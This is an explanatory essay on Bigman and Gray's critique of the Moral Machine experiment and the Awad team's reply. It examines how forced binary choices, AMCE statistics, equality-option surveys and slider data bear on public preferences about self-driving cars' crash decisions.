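# Bigman and Gray's critique of the Moral Machine experiment, and the authors' reply

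## What did the Moral Machine ask, and how were preferences calculated from the answers?

In March 2020 the journal *Nature* published a dispute about what people want a self-driving car to do when it cannot avoid killing someone. An earlier study had found that people want the car to favour some kinds of people over others. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, the psychologists Bigman and Gray (2020) challenged this finding and argued that the study had hidden a widespread wish for equal treatment. Their article was a Matters Arising, *Nature*'s format for short challenges to papers it has published, and the study's authors replied in the same issue.

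The finding came from an online study that Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) reported in *The Moral Machine experiment*. The dispute is about how the study asked its question and how it turned the answers into numbers.

### What a user saw

The Moral Machine was a public website built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and opened in June 2016. In each scenario of its main mode, visitors saw two drawings of a self-driving car whose brakes had failed. The car stayed on course in one drawing and swerved in the other, and skulls marked the people or pets who would die in each. Visitors answered the question "What should the self-driving car do?" by clicking on one of the drawings. A session had thirteen scenarios, and people could play as many sessions as they liked or leave partway through one.

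Visitors to the site had to choose one of two outcomes. They could not call the outcomes equally bad, tell the car to ignore who was in the road, or leave the choice to chance. Awad and colleagues call this a "forced choice" in the supplement to their paper.

Each of the two groups had between one and five characters, from a cast of 20 that included a baby in a stroller, a pregnant woman, male and female doctors, athletes and executives, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat. The site did not simply throw them together. In every session, two scenarios dealt with each of six attributes:

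- species (humans or pets)
- number of characters
- age
- gender
- physical fitness
- social status

The thirteenth scenario was entirely random. A gender scenario matched each female character with her male counterpart, such as a female athlete with a male athlete, so the groups differed in gender but not in occupation or age. A scenario about numbers put the same characters on both sides, then added one or more to one side.

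The software also set three more attributes at random in every scenario: which group would die if the car stayed on course, whether the people were pedestrians or passengers, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. This made nine attributes in all and about 26 million possible scenarios, not counting the fully random ones.

One scene printed in the paper shows how the mixture let different motives lead to the same choice. If the car stays on course, it kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal. If it swerves, it kills its three passengers, a man, a woman and a boy. A visitor may keep the car on course to save the younger group, to protect passengers, to put the law-abiding first, or just because they dislike the idea of a car that swerves into somebody.

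By December 2017 the site had collected 39.61 million decisions from about 2.3 million volunteers in 233 countries and territories. After a session, users could fill in an optional survey about themselves, and most of those who did were men, had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties. The survey also let users set a slider for each of the nine attributes. The team first published the slider data in its 2020 reply.

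### From clicks to preferences

The site collected stated preferences, which are choices people make in hypothetical situations. Economists often prefer to study what people actually do, such as what they buy. In their reply to Bigman and Gray, the Moral Machine team explained that this was not possible because no record of real consumer choices existed yet, and that anyone who wanted to settle the ethics of self-driving cars before they reached the market could only ask people what they preferred.

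The team used conjoint analysis to separate the motives that could lie behind a single choice. In a conjoint study, people choose between or rate options whose attributes the researcher varies at random and independently of each other. Political scientists use the method to study elections, showing respondents invented candidates who differ in age, gender, education and income. In the Moral Machine, over many choices, young groups are in the car's path about as often as elderly groups, and cross illegally about as often. If users still spare the young more, age must be the reason. Every added attribute multiplies the number of combinations, so ordinary surveys handle only a few attributes, and the team wanted millions of users.

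The result for each attribute is its average marginal component effect, or AMCE. For age it is

AMCE = Pr(spared, if young) − Pr(spared, if elderly),

averaged over all the other attributes and over all respondents. To compute it, Awad and colleagues split every decision into two records, one per group, and gave each record a 1 if the user had spared the group and a 0 if not. A simple regression of these ones and zeros on the attribute then yields the difference between the two averages.

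Suppose users have answered 1,000 scenarios that set a young group against an elderly one. In half of them, the young group is in the car's path, so the car must swerve to save it. In the other half, the elderly group is in the car's path.

| | Young group in the car's path | Elderly group in the car's path | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Users spare the young | 350 | 400 | 750 |
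| Users spare the elderly | 150 | 100 | 250 |

In the first column, the young survive with probability 0.70 and the elderly with probability 0.30, a difference of 0.40. In the second, the difference is 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60. The AMCE for age is the average of these two differences, 0.50. The same table gives an AMCE for inaction. The car stays on course in 550 scenarios (the 150 in the first column where the elderly live and the 400 in the second where the young live) and swerves in the other 450. The AMCE for inaction is therefore 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10.

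The 0.50 is the difference between two probabilities. It does not mean that half of the users want to save the young. In this example users spared the young in 75% of the scenarios, but the counts don't show how many people made those choices or how consistent each person was. When every scenario sets the two sides of an attribute against each other, the share of choices that went to the favoured side is (1 + AMCE) / 2. An AMCE of zero therefore means an even split, with no systematic effect of the attribute. The scale runs from −1 to 1, as Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2025) explain in *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment*, and a negative value means a preference for the opposite side.

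The size of an AMCE also depends on which scenarios the designers include. If half of the age scenarios had set young against young or elderly against elderly, the AMCE in the example would drop from 0.50 to 0.25, even with the same preferences. Exactly one of the two groups survives in those scenarios whatever the user prefers, so each age would survive half the time. Awad and colleagues point this out. They had begun to add a few scenarios with similar groups on both sides, but left them out of the main results to keep the nine numbers comparable.

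### The nine results

The 2018 paper shows the nine AMCEs as bars without printed values. Its text and supplement give two of the values, 0.49 for age and 0.06 for inaction. *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences*, a chapter by Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair (2024), gives all nine, and its figures match those two and follow the order of the bars. The last column below shows each AMCE as a share of choices, calculated with the formula above.

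| Users tended to spare | Rather than | AMCE | Approximate share of choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | Pets | 0.58 | 79% |
| More characters | Fewer characters | 0.51 | 75.5% |
| The young | The elderly | 0.49 | 74.5% |
| People crossing legally | People crossing illegally | 0.35 | 67.5% |
| Higher social status | Lower social status | 0.35 | 67.5% |
| The fit | The large | 0.16 | 58% |
| Women | Men | 0.12 | 56% |
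| Pedestrians | Passengers | 0.10 | 55% |
| Those whom staying on course saves | Those whom swerving saves | 0.06 | 53% |

Some of these labels are broader than the comparisons behind them. "Social status" compares only homeless people with executives, because the team dropped the scenarios with doctors, criminals and pregnant women from that estimate. The figure for legal crossing comes only from scenes with pedestrians on both sides, and the figure for pedestrians against passengers comes only from scenes without traffic lights. The figure for numbers, 0.51, is also an average. The effect grew with each extra character, and two extra characters produced an effect of about that size.

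The analysis covers 35.2 million observations, so sampling error hardly matters. The standard error for age, for example, is 0.0008. The team also checked the assumptions of conjoint analysis by computing the AMCEs separately for each of the thirteen scenarios in a session, and for the drawings on the left and on the right. The estimates barely changed. They were somewhat larger among users who had opened the written description of a scene, so unclear drawings had probably not inflated them.

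Researchers have since reused both the human AMCEs and the two-choice question to study language models. Ahmad and Takemoto (2024), in *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, asked 52 models to answer "Case 1" or "Case 2" to scenarios of this kind and compared their AMCEs with the human ones. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, extended the comparison to 75 model configurations, treated the nine human AMCEs as the target, and found that a tenfold increase in model size reduced the distance from that target by about 21%.

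### What the team concluded

Awad and colleagues singled out the three strongest preferences, which were for sparing humans, more lives and the young. They called these possible "building blocks" for machine ethics, or at least topics that policymakers have to consider. They asked the public because ethicists' agreement on a rule would be useless if citizens rejected the rule and therefore refused to buy the cars or tolerate them on the road.

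None of the nine preferences reversed when the team split the 492,921 users whose survey answers it analysed by age, gender, education, income, politics or religion. Both men and women, for example, spared female characters more often than male ones, though women did so more strongly. Preferences differed more between countries, and the team used the nine AMCEs to group 130 of them into Western, Eastern and Southern clusters. The preference for the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster, which includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia. In the Southern cluster, made up largely of Latin American countries, the preference for humans over pets was weaker and the preferences for women and for fit people were strong. Users in countries with more economic inequality also treated rich and poor characters more unequally.

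The team did not conclude from this that carmakers should program the nine preferences into cars. They state in the supplement that they do not endorse valuing some humans above others. In the paper, they warn that a self-selected sample cannot definitively show what societies want, and they ask policymakers to be "if not responsive, at least cognizant" of moral preferences in their countries.

They applied this to the only official guidelines at the time, which a German ethics commission had issued in 2017. Rule 7 puts human life above animal life, and the Moral Machine's users clearly agreed. Rule 9 leaves open whether a car may sacrifice a few people to save many, and the team thought it useful for regulators to know that such programming would have strong public support. But Rule 9 also forbids any distinction by personal features such as age, which conflicted with the data. Awad and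 colleagues said that a government which gives children no special status must be able to explain why, and must expect a strong backlash when a self-driving car sacrifices children, but they did not say that Germany should change the rule.

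## What did people choose when they could ask for equal treatment?

A Moral Machine user who thought that cars should ignore gender still had to choose one of two drawings. The site recorded that choice just as it recorded one from someone who valued women's lives above men's. Bigman and Gray suspected that many of the people counted in the 2018 results wanted equal treatment, so they ran surveys that offered it as an answer. Most people chose that answer on most questions.

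### The argument

Bigman and Gray argue that asking whether a car should kill men or women assumes that it should treat them differently, so the answers reveal little about whether people would rather have the car ignore gender. As reasons to expect that many people would, they cite the US Constitution, the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, guideline 9 of the German ethics code, and psychological research on egalitarian motives in adults and young children. If that many people want equal treatment and users had no way to choose it, the apparent preferences for women, the young and the rich may come from the study's design.

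Bigman and Gray call the method "relatively insensitive" to a wish for equality, which allows that it might detect some of that wish. Constitutions and ethics codes are weak evidence of what the public wants from a car in a crash. An earlier survey of nearly 2,000 people, by three of the Moral Machine's authors, provides more direct evidence. According to Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World*, respondents thought a car should give equal weight to its occupants and pedestrians, but they would rather buy one that put its occupants first.

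Bigman and Gray also imagine a Moral Machine that made users choose between black and white people. The pooled answers might reveal a racial bias, but this would not mean that people want self-driving cars to discriminate by race. They argue that the same logic applies to gender, age and status.

The comparison shows that people's forced choices can differ from how they want cars to behave, though it is less clear that this is true for every attribute. Few people would defend letting someone die because of their race, but many would defend saving a child before a pensioner because the child has more life ahead. Only a survey can show whether the public views age the same way as race, and Bigman and Gray's surveys gave quite different results for different attributes.

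### What became of the German rule

Guideline 9 comes from the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), a panel of lawyers, philosophers, engineers and industry representatives that the German transport minister appointed. The guideline bans distinctions by personal features and forbids offsetting victims against one another, but it allows that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable.

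German law later adopted the core of this rule. In July 2021 parliament passed what *The German Act on Autonomous Driving* (Kriebitz, Max and Lütge, 2022) describes as the first comprehensive national law on the subject. The law covers vehicles that drive themselves within officially approved areas, and requires each to have an accident-avoidance system. If the system cannot avoid harming one person or another, it must not "provide for further weighting on the basis of personal characteristics" (translation from Paulo and colleagues, 2024). In May 2026, *Autonomes Fahren*, by parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages), still described the sections added in 2021 as the rules for such vehicles.

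The act does not define "personal characteristics", so, as Kriebitz and colleagues point out, it leaves open whether a car may hit a jaywalker to spare someone who is obeying the law. They doubt that obeying a traffic rule is a characteristic in the same sense as age or ethnicity. Bigman and Gray count lawfulness as a personal feature, and their respondents were more divided on it than on any other.

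### Adding a third answer

In April 2019, Bigman and Gray recruited 3,003 people in the United States and the United Kingdom for study 1 through Prolific, a website that supplies survey participants. They set quotas for age, gender and ethnicity so that each sample would resemble its country's population. After a few days they relaxed the age quota, and older Americans remained under-represented. They excluded four empty responses and 647 people who failed at least one of three attention checks, which left 1,174 people in the US and 1,178 in the UK, or 2,352 in total.

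Participants answered eight survey questions, one for each Moral Machine attribute except species. Each question was about a general policy on that attribute alone, with no drawings or mixed groups. A random 1,129 participants chose between two answers, such as programming the car to "kill men and save women" or the reverse. The other 1,223 also had an equality option, which for gender was to "treat the lives of men and women equally".

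Participants were randomly assigned to two separate groups, which makes the comparison fair. In the group that had to choose between saving men and saving women, 87.7% chose women. When the other group could also choose to treat them equally, 97.9% did so. Bigman and Gray write that people "actually preferred" equality, which may wrongly suggest that the same people changed their minds. At most 2.1% of the second group wanted the car to favour either gender, so most of those who saved women in the first group would presumably have chosen equality if they could.

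The equality option was the most common answer to every question except the one about saving more or fewer people. But it was also the only answer that did not mention killing, and some people may have chosen it for that reason alone. Bigman and Gray ran study 2 to rule this out. In July 2019 they recruited 1,004 Americans through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and let all of them choose from three answers. In the equality option, the car would now decide whom to kill and whom to save "without considering whether it is a man or a woman", with matching wording for the other attributes. They excluded 157 people who failed an attention check, which should leave 847, but the article reports 843.

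The table compares the two studies on three attributes. The figures for age and number come from the supplement to Bigman and Gray's article, as reported in Paulo and colleagues' chapter.

| Question | Study 1, two answers | Study 1, chose equality | Study 2, chose to ignore the attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women or men | 87.7% saved women | 97.9% | 92.6% |
| Children or elderly people | 96.1% saved children | 77.3% | 61.1% |
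| More or fewer people | 99.6% saved more | 39.7% | 17.9% |

In study 2, 88.8% also wanted the car to ignore fitness and 84.7% wanted it to ignore social status, but 53.1% wanted it to spare people who were obeying the law. In *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025) suggest that people might reject equal treatment here because a jaywalker may be responsible for causing the dilemma, whereas nobody is responsible for being old or male.

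People also disagreed about age, but only about whether it should count. In study 2, 38.8% wanted to save the young over the elderly, and almost nobody wanted the reverse. A regulator who considered only the majority view would tell cars to ignore age, overruling a large minority who all want cars to favor the young.

One of the attention checks may have raised the share of people choosing equal treatment a little. It asked participants whether they could have chosen to treat people equally. Those who had skimmed past that option, and so had not chosen it, were more likely to fail the check and be excluded. This cannot have changed the result for gender. Even if all 157 people excluded from study 2 would have picked one of the other two answers, 78% would still have ignored gender, and just over half would have ignored age.

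Bigman and Gray acknowledge that their samples were far smaller than the Moral Machine's, but argue that quotas make study 1 a better guide to the US and UK populations than a sample of volunteers would be. They also accept that preferences may differ between cultures, but say this does not affect their main point, because a question with only two answers does not let people in any country express a preference for equality. This is a fair criticism of the method, but the surveys cannot show that people in Japan or Brazil, for example, would choose the equality option as often.

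### Did the forced answers match the Moral Machine's?

Bigman and Gray say that the two-option group's answers "closely match" the Moral Machine's global results, and that this validates their simpler method. Their comparison uses this group as a stand-in for the Moral Machine. If the group's answers differ from the Moral Machine's, then adding a third answer to this survey may not show what it would have done on the website.

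The AMCE is a difference between two probabilities, so its nearest equivalent in study 1 is the gap between the percentages of participants who chose each side. For gender, that gap is 87.7 − 12.3, or about 75 percentage points.

| Preference | Moral Machine (AMCE × 100) | Study 1, two answers |
|---|---|---|
| Women over men | 12 | 75 |
| The young over the elderly | 49 | 92 |
| More people over fewer | 51 | 99 |

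For these three attributes, the gaps are in the same direction and the same order in both sets of results, with number first, age second and gender third. But the gaps are larger in Bigman and Gray's survey, about six times as large for gender and nearly twice as large for number and age.

Much of the difference probably comes from how many things vary at once. Bigman and Gray's gender question mentions only gender, so someone who barely cares about gender must still choose and has nothing else to go by. If most such people lean slightly the same way, perhaps because of the old custom of saving women and children first, their choices will produce a large majority. The 87.7% therefore measures how many people lean towards saving women, not how strongly they lean.

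In the Moral Machine, the same people would have had other factors to consider, such as who was crossing illegally or whom the car would hit if it stayed on course. Suppose these factors decide 84 out of 100 gender scenarios, favouring the women in 42 and the men in 42. In the remaining 16, users have only gender to go by. If they split as Bigman and Gray's respondents did, they save the women in 14 and the men in 2. Women then survive in 56 scenarios and men in 44, which gives an AMCE of 0.12, the 2018 value.

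I chose the 84 and the 16 to give the right total, so the example shows only that one weak preference could produce both results.

Carelessness could also contribute. People who click at random pull an AMCE towards zero, and Bigman and Gray's attention checks removed many such people from their data.

Tie-breaking partly supports Bigman and Gray, because someone who slightly prefers to save women can consistently do so when there are two answers and choose equality when there are three. But it also makes gender a poor example of what the Moral Machine got wrong. Awad and colleagues had found only a weak preference for women and never suggested that nine in ten people want cars to favour women.

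Age is the more serious case. An AMCE of 0.49 means that age often outweighed the other considerations in a scene. Yet 77.3% of respondents in study 1 and 61.1% in study 2 did not want the car to consider age. A slight preference that only breaks ties cannot easily explain both results.

### Did people just avoid a hard choice?

Survey researchers have long known that a middle answer attracts some people who would otherwise take a side. Some of them hold the middle view, while others want to avoid an unpleasant decision or save effort. Choosing whether men or women should die is especially unpleasant, so some of the 97.9% may have chosen equal treatment to avoid the decision. In their chapter, Paulo and colleagues raise the related possibility that participants might prefer not to make such decisions at all and to leave them to experts, for example.

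The question about numbers gives this objection some support. When people had only two answers, 99.6% saved the larger group, so the choice can't have been close. Yet 39.7% chose equality when it was available. A wish to ignore personal features does not explain this, because the number of people is not a personal feature. Some respondents may have objected on principle to weighing lives by number, as the German commission did when it forbade setting victims off against one another. Others may have liked an answer that condemned nobody.

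The same question also limits how many people the objection can apply to. Anyone who takes the third answer out of habit, whatever the question, would have taken it on numbers too, and only 17.9% did so in study 2. Even if all of them answered out of habit, about 75% of the whole sample would still have chosen to ignore gender for some other reason. About 43% would still have chosen to ignore age, slightly more than the 38.8% who wanted to save the young.

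This calculation does not account for people who avoid only the hard questions. Respondents have an obvious reason to choose when the groups differ in number but not when they differ in gender, so avoidance would also produce a high share of equal-treatment answers for gender and a low share for numbers. A separate answer such as "I would rather not decide" could have distinguished these people from those who want a car that ignores gender, but neither study included one.

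Study 3 avoids the problem by having no middle answer. Bigman and Gray ran it on Mechanical Turk in April 2019, before the other two studies, with 1,009 Americans. They excluded 16 and asked the remaining 993 which of two self-driving cars should be allowed on the road. One car decided using only structural features, such as saving more people or staying on course. The other also used personal features, such as age, gender and status. Of the 993 participants, 89.9% chose the first car.

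Participants could not avoid this question, and a large majority still chose the car that ignores personal features. The result also answers a practical worry about equal treatment, since the car they chose has rules to follow when it must hit someone. Bigman and Gray add that such a car is easier to build than one that takes personal features into account, because it can treat people equally simply by not detecting their age or gender.

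But the second car combined several personal features, and participants had to accept or reject them together. Someone who wanted cars to save children but was appalled by cars that save the rich would have had to reject both. There were probably many such people. In study 2, which recruited from the same marketplace, 38.8% wanted to save the young, while only 10.1% in study 3 chose the car that used personal features. If the two samples held similar views, at least 28 in every 100 people wanted cars to favour the young but rejected the car that would have done so.

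People may also have had reasons other than equality for choosing the simpler car. Bigman and Gray cite their own earlier research, which found that people dislike machines making moral decisions, and a car that ignores personal features makes fewer such decisions. To separate these motives, a survey would have to offer cars that differ in one personal feature at a time, so people could reject a car that takes status into account and still accept one that takes age into account.

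## How well does the Moral Machine team's reply hold up?

In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020), Awad, Dsouza and colleagues concede a good deal to Bigman and Gray. They accept that how researchers measure preferences can affect what they find, and that the site's users could not explicitly ask for equal treatment. They also accept that the two sets of results disagree about saving children, but think the methods differ too much for a direct comparison.

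The Moral Machine team still defends the experiment. They argue that users who thought age irrelevant could have ignored it, and that the wording of Bigman and Gray's equality option made it look better than the alternatives. They also report that an unpublished part of the Moral Machine, which let users ask for equality, mostly confirmed the 2018 results.

### Could users have ignored age?

The two groups in every scenario differed in at least two ways. Even when the people differed only in age, one group was in the car's path and the other was not. A user could therefore ignore age and decide every case by, for example, keeping the car on course. Awad and colleagues argue that if millions of users had done this, the effect of age would have disappeared and age would have ranked last among the nine attributes.

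That is true if nearly everyone ignores age, but not if half of the users do. Suppose half ignore age and the other half always spare the young. Because the site set the other attributes at random, the users who ignore age will spare the young about 50% of the time. Overall, the young survive in 75% of the age scenarios and the elderly in 25%, which gives an AMCE of 0.5. The AMCE would also be 0.5 if nobody ignored age, with 75% of users always sparing the young and 25% always sparing the elderly.

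| Users | Young survive | AMCE | Ignore age | Spare the young once and the elderly once in two scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half ignore age, half always spare the young | 75% | 0.5 | 50% | 25% |
| 75% always spare the young, 25% always spare the elderly | 75% | 0.5 | 0% | 0% |

The 2018 value for age was 0.49. If the site's 2.3 million users had resembled the first population, more than a million would have ignored age, yet age would still have had the third-largest effect of the nine.

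The last column suggests a better test. Each full session contained two age scenarios, so the team could have counted how many users spared the younger group once and the older group once. The count would be messy because real users are less consistent than these imaginary ones. Awad and colleagues also explain in the 2018 supplement that some age scenarios set children against adults or adults against the elderly, which would complicate the count further. Even so, the count would show more than the AMCE does about how many people ignored age. The team reports no such count in its reply.

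The AMCE does at least limit how large that number can be. Over many scenarios, a user who ignores age has an average effect of 0, and no user's effect can exceed 1. If everyone makes the same number of choices, an AMCE of 0.49 means that at most 51% of users ignored age. But in both study 1 and study 2, more than 60% of respondents wanted cars to ignore it. Either the Moral Machine's users held different views from the survey respondents, or some people who want cars to ignore age still spare the young when they have to choose. The team overlooks the second possibility by assuming that anyone who wants an age-blind car will also ignore age when choosing.

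### What an AMCE says about the majority

Political scientists have had a similar argument about elections. In *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?* (2022), Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik show that the results of conjoint experiments don't establish what most voters prefer, although political scientists often report them as if they did. They also show that an AMCE can even indicate the opposite of what the majority prefers.

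For cars, the AMCE could favour the young even if most users preferred to save the elderly. Suppose 40% of users always spare the young. The other 60% prefer to save the elderly, but so weakly that other considerations usually decide, and they spare the elderly in only 55% of scenarios. The young then survive in 67% of all scenarios (0.40 × 100% + 0.60 × 45%), which gives an AMCE of 0.34 in their favour.

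Defenders of the measure accept the arithmetic but don't think it counts against the AMCE. Real candidates differ in many ways at once, so election results depend on how much voters care about an attribute as well as which version of it they prefer. Most voters might prefer a right-handed candidate to an otherwise identical left-handed one, but hardly anybody votes on that basis, so the AMCE for handedness would be close to zero. In a well-designed experiment, the AMCE gives an attribute's average effect on a candidate's share of the vote, which is what most election researchers want to know. The defenders warn against reading it as the fraction of people who prefer an attribute, and say that asking about the attribute directly may be a better way to measure that fraction.

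Bigman and Gray asked direct questions of this kind, so their method suits a different purpose from the team's. Awad and colleagues say that theirs measures how much moral priorities weigh against each other, and the AMCE is a reasonable choice for that. But a parliament deciding whether cars may consider age is deciding about one attribute, so it needs to know how many people want cars to consider it. The 2018 paper used its result for age to warn about the German rule against considering personal features, although an AMCE of 0.49 doesn't measure how many people oppose that rule.

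### The missing word "kill"

The reply's second argument is that study 1 leaves the word "kill" out of the equality option, which makes that option "instantly more attractive at a surface level". Awad and colleagues suggest an opposite wording that they call just as valid, in which the car "should indiscriminately kill children and elderly people".

The Moral Machine team's wording is not quite as valid as Bigman and Gray's. Taken literally, it has the car kill both groups, whereas a car that ignores age still kills only one. But the wording in study 1 was lopsided, which is why Bigman and Gray had run study 2 with an equality option that mentions killing.

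The team uses study 2 to support its own position. According to the accepted manuscript of the reply, the share choosing equality was lower than in study 1 by "16 to 27 percentage points" on half of the eight questions. The version printed in *Nature* garbles this into a decrease "by 16 percentage points to 27%". The figures for age and number fit the manuscript but not the printed version. The share choosing equality fell 16 points for age, from 77.3% to 61.1%, and 22 points for number, from 39.7% to 17.9%.

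Gender, fitness and status cannot be among the four questions with large drops. In study 2, between 84.7% and 92.6% of respondents still chose equality on these three, and a 16-point drop to 84.7% would require a starting share above 100%. The large drops were therefore on questions about age, number, lawfulness, passengers versus pedestrians, or staying on course versus swerving. So wording may explain part of the support for equality where people are divided, but it can't explain away the support on gender, fitness or status.

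Even the drops may be due partly to differences between the two studies' samples rather than to wording, since respondents were not randomly assigned to one wording or the other. The printed reply says only that the wording "appeared to have an effect", which is a more cautious claim than the manuscript's.

The objection also does not touch study 3, which had no equality option to make attractive. The team does not discuss that study.

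### Do direct questions invite respectable answers?

Awad and colleagues also suspect that the surveys were affected by social desirability, the tendency to give answers that make a person look good. Few people would want to tell a researcher that a rich man's life is worth more than a poor man's. The team offers no evidence of this effect in the surveys, and adds that other methods may have the same problem.

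Caro-Burnett and Kaneko (2021) provide some indirect evidence in *Is Society Ready for A.I. Ethical Decision Making?* Their first experiment had 529 participants, most of them university students in Asia and South America. Participants saw a driver who had already hit one group of people to save another, and rated the decision from one to five stars. Some rated a human driver, some an AI, and some both. The AI's ratings were no lower than the human's.

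Participants then rated a general statement that it is acceptable to let one kind of driver make ethical decisions. The statement about AI scored about 0.7 stars lower than the one about experienced human drivers. So people who had shown no bias when judging particular decisions were wary of AI when asked directly. The plain version of this question resembled one from Bigman and Gray's earlier research on machines and moral decisions.

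To find out why, Caro-Burnett and Kaneko varied the statement about AI. With the plain version, the gap between AI and human drivers was 0.80 stars. It shrank to 0.38 when the researchers told participants to give their personal opinion regardless of what society might think, and was 0.82 when they told participants to answer for society regardless of their own opinion. The researchers conclude that people given the plain version largely answer with what they believe society would accept. They estimate the weight people give to society's presumed view at between 0.96 and 1.20, where 1 would mean that people ignore their own opinion completely. The estimate is rough, since a weight above 1 makes no sense in their model.

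If the same thing happened in Bigman and Gray's surveys, some respondents chose equality because they thought it was the accepted view. This is possible, but the experiment compared AI with human drivers and did not measure views on equal treatment. Judging one decision is also a different task from giving general permission, so people could answer the two differently without trying to look good. Nearly half of the gap remained when participants gave their personal opinion.

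### What did the sliders show?

The team's third argument rests on slider data from the optional survey. The "Age preference" slider had a baby at the left end and an elderly person at the right, and users moved it towards the lives they wanted to save. They could put it in the middle to ask for equal treatment.

Awad and colleagues published the final positions for 585,531 users. Most of the results agreed with the 2018 findings:

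- For species, number, age and lawfulness, answers leaned clearly towards humans, more lives, the young and people crossing legally. The middle was not the most common position.
- For gender, fitness, passengers against pedestrians, and staying on course against swerving, the middle was the most common position. The 2018 preferences on these four had been weak.
- For social status, the middle was also the most common position, although the AMCE of 0.35 had indicated a fairly strong preference for executives over homeless people.

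The team describes the sliders as essentially Bigman and Gray's method without the loaded wording. The sliders do avoid the word "kill", and each covers one attribute. But the site started each slider at a rough estimate of the user's preference, based on the choices the user had just made, rather than in the middle. Someone who had spared the young would probably find the age slider already on the young side.

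People's answers tend to stay close to the starting point they are given, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Here the user's own forced choices set the sliders' starting positions, so some of the agreement between the sliders and the AMCEs comes from the design of the page. This applies to the weak preferences too, since a user who had spared women once and men once may have found the gender slider close to the middle and left it there.

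More than 99% of users who saw the page moved at least one of the nine sliders, but not necessarily the same one. The team therefore also plotted each slider using only the people who had moved it, and calls this a stronger test. These plots include between 190,862 and 581,496 users. For the slider that the fewest people moved, the plot excludes about two thirds of the 585,531 users, including anyone who left it in place because they agreed with the suggested position. Those who did move a slider may still have stopped closer to its starting point than they would have if it had started elsewhere.

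All of these people had volunteered twice, by visiting the site and then by agreeing to the survey. The second step probably made little difference, since Awad and colleagues had found that survey takers had similar AMCEs to users in general. The site varied whether the survey came before or after a page comparing the user's choices with other users', so some people had just seen that comparison when they took the survey. This could have influenced their answers, and the team could check by comparing the two groups.

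The meaning of a slider's midpoint is also uncertain. It had no label, so a user might leave the slider there to ask for equal treatment or because they had no opinion. According to the 2018 supplement, the survey was meant to collect users' views of "their own moral priorities", not their views on how to program a car. A person can care more about saving children and still think that cars should not take age into account.

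Finally, Awad and colleagues plot the slider distributions and describe their shape, but do not report the share of users who chose the middle. Because the scale is continuous, that share may be small even if the middle was the most common position. So there is no slider percentage to compare with the 61.1% who wanted cars to ignore age in study 2.

Awad and colleagues concede the most on status. They suggest that users had an implicit bias against low-status victims and would probably be unhappy if cars acted on it. Bigman and Gray had made the same point with their imagined choice between black and white people. The status result also weakens the team's first argument. Users who wanted equal treatment could have ignored status in their choices, but by the team's own account many did not.

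### Where the methods agree

The table compares the three methods. The sliders have no percentages, so their column shows only which way answers leaned, or "equality" where the middle position was the most common.

| Attribute | AMCE (2018) | Chose the equality option | Sliders | Do the two sides agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Species | 0.58 for humans | Not asked | Humans | No comparison possible |
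| Number | 0.51 for more people | 39.7% in study 1, 17.9% in study 2 | More lives | Yes, save more |
| Age | 0.49 for the young | 77.3% in study 1, 61.1% in study 2 | The young | No |
| Lawfulness | 0.35 for legal crossing | Most common answer in study 1, at most 46.9% in study 2 | Legal crossing | Depends on the wording |
| Social status | 0.35 for higher status | 84.7% in study 2 | Equality | Yes, once users had sliders |
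| Fitness | 0.16 for the fit | 88.8% in study 2 | Equality | Yes, equality |
| Gender | 0.12 for women | 97.9% in study 1, 92.6% in study 2 | Equality | Yes, equality |
| Pedestrians or passengers | 0.10 for pedestrians | Most common answer in study 1 | Equality | Yes, equality |
| Staying on course or swerving | 0.06 for staying | Most common answer in study 1 | Equality | Yes, equality |

The two sides conflict mainly over age, and neither side's evidence settles the question. The sliders started from users' forced choices, which favoured the young. The surveys asked directly about a policy, and support for equality was 16 points lower in the study that used the less flattering wording. Awad and colleagues suggest that people may have no single, settled preference, and that each method may bring out a different part of what they think. That is plausible for age, since the same person may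 want to save the child in the road and also object to a law that ranks people by age.

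## What happened when later studies offered other third options?

Bigman and Gray's equality option had the car treat two people equally, but it did not specify what the car would do if it could save only one of them. Respondents who chose it may therefore have wanted quite different behavior. Some may have pictured a car that stays on course, and others a car that chooses at random whom to save.

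Later surveys offered specific procedures instead of a general promise of equality. Most people still wanted cars to ignore gender, but support for ignoring age fell below half. Other researchers let language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, choose neutral answers, and this also changed the results.

### Impartiality needs a decision rule

In their 2025 article on impartiality, Paulo and colleagues argue that "equality" is the wrong name for what people wanted in 2020. They prefer "impartiality" in the philosopher Bernard Gert's sense, in which a choice is impartial if a certain kind of consideration does not influence it. Impartiality about gender rules out the car killing a man because he is a man. It does not determine whom the car should hit, so programmers also need a decision rule.

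Their main example is a car heading towards a woman, with a man in the path it would take if it swerved. If the rule is to do nothing, the car stays on course and the woman dies. The decision is impartial because her gender plays no part in it. But she has no chance of surviving and the man is never in danger, which is hard to call equal treatment. A random draw is also impartial, and it gives them equal chances.

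The table compares three rules in this case and two others. In the second case, three people are ahead and one is in the path the car would take if it swerved. In the third, a mother and her child are ahead. Staying on course kills both, swerving left kills only the child, and swerving right kills only the mother.

| Rule | Woman ahead, man to the side | Three ahead, one to the side | Mother and child ahead |
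|---|---|---|---|
| Stay on course | The woman dies | Three die | Both die |
| Choose at random | Each has a 50% chance of dying | 50% chance that three die | One chance in three that both die |
| Save the most lives | No answer | One dies | Swerve, but in either direction |

No single rule works well in all three cases, but programmers can combine rules. For the mother and child, Paulo and colleagues suggest that the car first rule out the path that kills both and then choose at random between the other two.

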